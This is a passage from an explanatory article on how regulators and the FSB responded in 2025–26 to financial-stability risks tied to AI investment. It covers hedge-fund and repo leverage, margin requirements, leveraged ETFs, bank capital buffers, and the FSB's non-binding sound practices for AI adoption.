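But the best models also help defenders. Pinsent Masons reports that on 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, urged businesses to use frontier AI to improve their security and said businesses had only "a limited window" to do so. A government that delayed a model's release could also delay these improvements. National rules also do little about a model that a developer in another country has released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. A staged release, in which banks and software makers get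 a model some weeks before the public, would partly address the delay to defenders but not the problem of downloadable models from abroad.

### Why share prices got only a warning

The FSB can't order its members to do anything, and in its press release it promised only to look at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". Its members have legal powers, but they rarely use them to bring share prices down.

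One reason is that regulators don't know what AI shares are worth any better than investors do. Another is that their most powerful tool, interest rates, affects everyone. In the earlier valuation example, an extra percentage point on the return investors demand cut the price of a fast-growing company by a quarter. If a central bank tried to cause that fall by raising rates by a point, a family with a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage would also pay about $3,000 more a year. Long-term yields might not rise by the full point, so the family could end up paying more while AI shares hardly moved.

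Authorities have been more willing to step in when prices fall. In August 1998 the Hong Kong government bought about $15 billion of local shares to stop a sell-off. American exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, again if it falls 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. A halt gives borrowers time to find cash and buyers time to think, but it may also encourage people to sell before trading stops. China introduced halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed the market on two of the first four trading days.

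Between these extremes, regulators can leave prices alone and limit the borrowing that would make a fall disorderly.

### Limits on borrowing by hedge funds and other nonbanks

In July 2025 the FSB finished its recommendations on leverage among nonbanks. Under them, each country would identify where such borrowing could threaten stability, collect the data it needs, and then choose from measures that include higher margins, minimum haircuts and direct limits on what a fund may borrow. According to a digest by the consultancy iason (2025), the recommendations also aim for regulators to share more data across borders and treat similar trades alike. If a fund needs $4 of its own money to hold $100 of bonds through repo but only $1 to hold them through a swap, it will use the swap, and a strict repo rule will achieve little.

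According to the digest, authorities should also fit their measures to local conditions and avoid accidentally disrupting markets. This flexibility made agreement easier, but it is also the recommendations' main weakness. A country that tightens its rules alone may lose trading to another, and its government may lose buyers for its bonds. By November 2026 the FSB's members were discussing how far they had implemented the recommendations and whether more was needed, 日本時事新聞 reports.

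Better data would be the easiest step. Archegos could borrow so much because each of its banks saw only its own loans. A regulator that added up the loans could have warned the banks before March 2021. At the November meeting, the members considered asking for public comment on ways to measure the danger from leveraged trading in government bonds. Data alone doesn't reduce borrowing, though. Hedge funds would also object to reporting the same trades to several regulators in different formats.

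Minimum haircuts would directly limit how much funds can borrow. In the earlier repo example, a fund with $2 of its own money had to sell half of its $100 of bonds when lenders doubled the haircut to 4 per cent. If a rule had set a minimum of 4 per cent from the start, the fund could have bought only $50 of bonds, and it would not have had to sell any when lenders asked for 4 per cent. Even if they had asked for 6 per cent, it would have had to sell only about $17 of bonds.

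The Bank of England proposed minimum haircuts for repo against British government bonds in a discussion paper in September 2025. Many lenders in that market ask for a haircut of zero or close to it, so funds can borrow almost without limit. With a 2 per cent minimum, the hedge funds that had borrowed nearly £100 billion in November 2025 would have had to put up about £2 billion of their own money.

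The paper's other main idea was to send more repo through a clearing house, which becomes the lender to every borrower and the borrower from every lender. It collects margin from everybody, sees all the positions and can cancel out offsetting trades. But it concentrates risk in one institution and may demand more margin in a crisis, when cash is scarce. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided in 2023 to require central clearing for much of the Treasury market, and in 2025 it postponed the deadline for repo to June 2027.

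The British ideas are still proposals, and the best objection to them is that they would raise government borrowing costs. If a fund had to put up twice as much of its own money for the basis trade described earlier, its return would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and many funds would invest elsewhere. The government would then have to offer higher yields to attract other buyers. The FSB avoided this problem in 2015, when it agreed minimum haircuts for some repo loans but exempted those secured on government bonds. Governments are borrowing heavily in 2026, which gives finance ministries a reason to prefer a slow timetable. But without tighter rules, they would still rely on buyers who may all leave in the same week, and would then have to pay higher yields at the worst time.

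### Limits on borrowing to buy shares

These measures for government bonds do not address the new concern in Bailey's letter, leverage in the stock market, but older tools do. The Federal Reserve sets the share of a purchase that American investors must pay with their own money when they borrow from a broker to buy stocks. It changed this requirement 22 times between 1934 and 1974, and allowed no borrowing for most of 1946. The requirement has been 50 per cent since 1974.

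If the Federal Reserve raised the requirement to 75 per cent, an investor with $100 could buy $133 of shares instead of $200. The shares would then have to fall by two-thirds, instead of one-third, before the investor's stake reached the usual 25 per cent minimum. The higher requirement would apply only to new purchases, so it wouldn't force anyone to sell.

Greenspan rejected tighter margin requirements during the dot-com boom. He argued that research had found little effect on share prices and that the rule would mainly hurt small investors, who had no other way to borrow. The second point is less convincing in 2026, because small investors who can't borrow from a broker can buy leveraged ETFs and options instead. But those products, along with the swaps available to hedge funds, also make the rule less effective. Even if it had no effect on prices, the rule could still reduce the risk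 of forced selling, which is what Bailey was worried about.

Regulators have also restricted leveraged funds. An SEC rule of 2020 in effect limits new American funds to twice the daily return, though it let existing threefold funds continue. In December 2025 SEC staff held up several companies' applications to offer more leverage. In Britain, the FCA has used its rules on how firms treat customers, warning firms that poor risk checks and unclear communication could break them. According to Kirui (2026), in *UK Watchdog Extends Consumer Duty Lens from CFDs to “Complex” Exchange Traded*, the number of British retail investors trading complex exchange-traded products rose by 23 per cent in the year to July 2025, and three of the ten most traded in London that December offered three times the daily return.

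Such warnings may keep out buyers who don't understand the product, but they don't reduce the funds' daily selling, since a fund has to sell the same amount after a fall whether or not its customers understood the risk. A cap on the multiple does more to reduce that selling, since a twofold fund sells only a third as much as a threefold fund of the same size.

### Bank capital and the private markets exercise

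Banks lend to hedge funds, private credit funds and data-centre developers, so their capital helps absorb losses from all three. Regulators can make banks build an extra capital buffer in good times and let them draw on it in bad times. Suppose a bank must have capital worth 10 per cent of its loans, and it has £10 billion of capital and £100 billion of loans. A £2 billion loss would leave it with £8 billion of capital, enough for only £80 billion of loans. With an extra £2 billion buffer, it could absorb the loss and keep lending £100 billion.

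This protects lending without requiring anyone to judge what AI shares are worth. But in December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. A week earlier, American regulators had eased a leverage limit for the largest banks, partly so that those banks could hold and trade more Treasuries when others were selling. There are reasonable arguments for both decisions. Strict rules for banks were one reason private credit grew so fast after 2008, and a bank with no room on its balance sheet can't buy bonds from a hedge fund in trouble. Still, it is odd to reduce a buffer while warning that several parts of the system could fail together.

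For private credit, the first difficulty is that no authority knows how the lenders would behave in a crisis. In December 2025 the Bank of England began an exercise to find out. The Bank gives banks, fund managers and other investors the same hypothetical global downturn, asks what each would do, and combines their answers. This can reveal conflicts between plans that look reasonable on their own. For example, a fund may plan to draw on its credit line while its bank plans to cut that line. An earlier exercise on bond markets, which ended in November 2024, found that some nonbanks expected to borrow through repo from banks that did not intend to lend.

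The Bank planned to publish the final results in early 2027. The exercise imposes no requirements, and firms may say they would react more calmly than they actually would. It mainly covers firms that matter to Britain, although most private credit is American. Regulators may still learn from it which limits are worth having, which they can't learn from loan totals alone.

### The G20's answer and the case for lighter rules

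The ministers and governors who met in Asheville had other priorities. The hosts wanted to focus on economic growth and government debt, according to Kirton's *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (2026). The main result was that every member except China agreed to act against "non-market" trade policies, according to AsiaOne's *G20 finance chiefs except China back action on distorted trade* (2026). The US government held a parallel meeting of business leaders and commerce ministers.

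In the chair's statement, which the US Treasury published, the members supported using AI to strengthen cyber resilience, the closest they came to Bailey's main request. They called for "responsible" development and adoption of AI but promised no protocols for releasing models. They also listed regulatory burdens among the obstacles to growth, committed to "modernizing" financial rules, and asked the FSB for principles to guide that work.

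The American government opposes strict rules for AI itself. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Most leading AI developers are based in the United States, so Bailey's request about model release can't achieve much without the government's support.

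Supporters of lighter rules are right that every rule costs money to follow, and that small firms find this hardest. Rules that slow AI adoption could also delay the productivity gains that shareholders and governments are counting on, which might contribute to the disappointment regulators fear. Financial rules also tend to accumulate, and some may no longer be worth their cost.

Bailey accepts part of this. In a November 2025 FSB letter, he told G20 leaders that it was the right time to modernise regulation in ways that supported growth "without sacrificing financial stability". He also noted that recent large shocks, unlike earlier ones, had not caused a loss of financial stability. The rules agreed after 2008 may be why the system held up, and if so, its resilience is a poor argument for relaxing them. That explanation is at least as likely as the one open to people who want lighter rules,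 that the system has room to spare.

How strict a rule should be depends mainly on who would bear the losses from a firm's mistakes. Lighter rules are easier to defend where those losses would fall on the firm's own owners. A bank has a strong reason to avoid software that makes bad loans, because it will bear the losses itself, but it has much less reason to worry about damage to other firms. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made this argument to the FSB about AI, and the argument applies equally to leverage. A hedge fund that sells bonds in a panic doesn't compensate the other holders for the lower price.

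### The October letter and the plans for 2027

In his October 2026 letter, which Basar's article introduces, Bailey called for continued vigilance and delivered the reports that the American presidency had requested. One contained draft principles for modernising regulation, on which the FSB asked for comments. Another reviewed how well the FSB designs policies that members can implement. A third covered public funds that can lend temporarily to a failing bank while the authorities restructure or close it, and Basar reports that it found gaps in members' arrangements. The third report bears most directly on a crash, since such funds can prevent one bank's failure from causing a panic.

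On 15 October, the FSB also published its final guidance on how financial firms should adopt AI, which contains 12 "sound practices". *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) describes them as a way to gain the benefits of AI while managing its risks. Some concern governance. A bank's board should make sure that the bank's use of AI fits the risks it is willing to take, and should make clear who is responsible. The rest cover the AI systems themselves, including the quality of their data, whether staff can explain the systems' decisions, human oversight, protection against cyberattacks and dependence on outside AI suppliers. According to 日本時事新聞, the FSB calls the practices a practical toolbox and strongly encourages boards to use them, but they are not binding.

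Better Markets had objected that the FSB's report understated the risk that many firms using similar models trained on similar data may all buy or sell at the same time. The report treated this mainly as a result of relying on the same suppliers, whereas Better Markets considered it a major risk in its own right. The objection is sound, because firms with different suppliers can still end up with models that react alike, much as those of computer-driven hedge funds did in August 2007. Firms that follow all 12 practices could therefore still add to the selling.

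The practices could reduce operational failures at banks, and those on cyber defence and suppliers support what Bailey asked for in August. None of the practices affects whether investors pay too much for AI shares or borrow too much to buy them.

At the November meeting in Basel, members raised the debt behind AI investment and discussed the programme for 2027, when Britain will hold the G20 presidency. They named four priorities: AI, global stablecoins (digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar), nonbanks, and cheaper, faster cross-border payments. For AI, they considered more work on keeping systems running, fraud, and whether to update older FSB guidance. The work on nonbanks would cover risk analysis, data gaps, checks on how members carry out recommendations, and information sharing between supervisors.

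The FSB will publish the final programme in early 2027. The proposed measures of leverage concern government bonds, so for now any new limit on borrowing to buy AI shares would have to come from national authorities such as the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the FCA.
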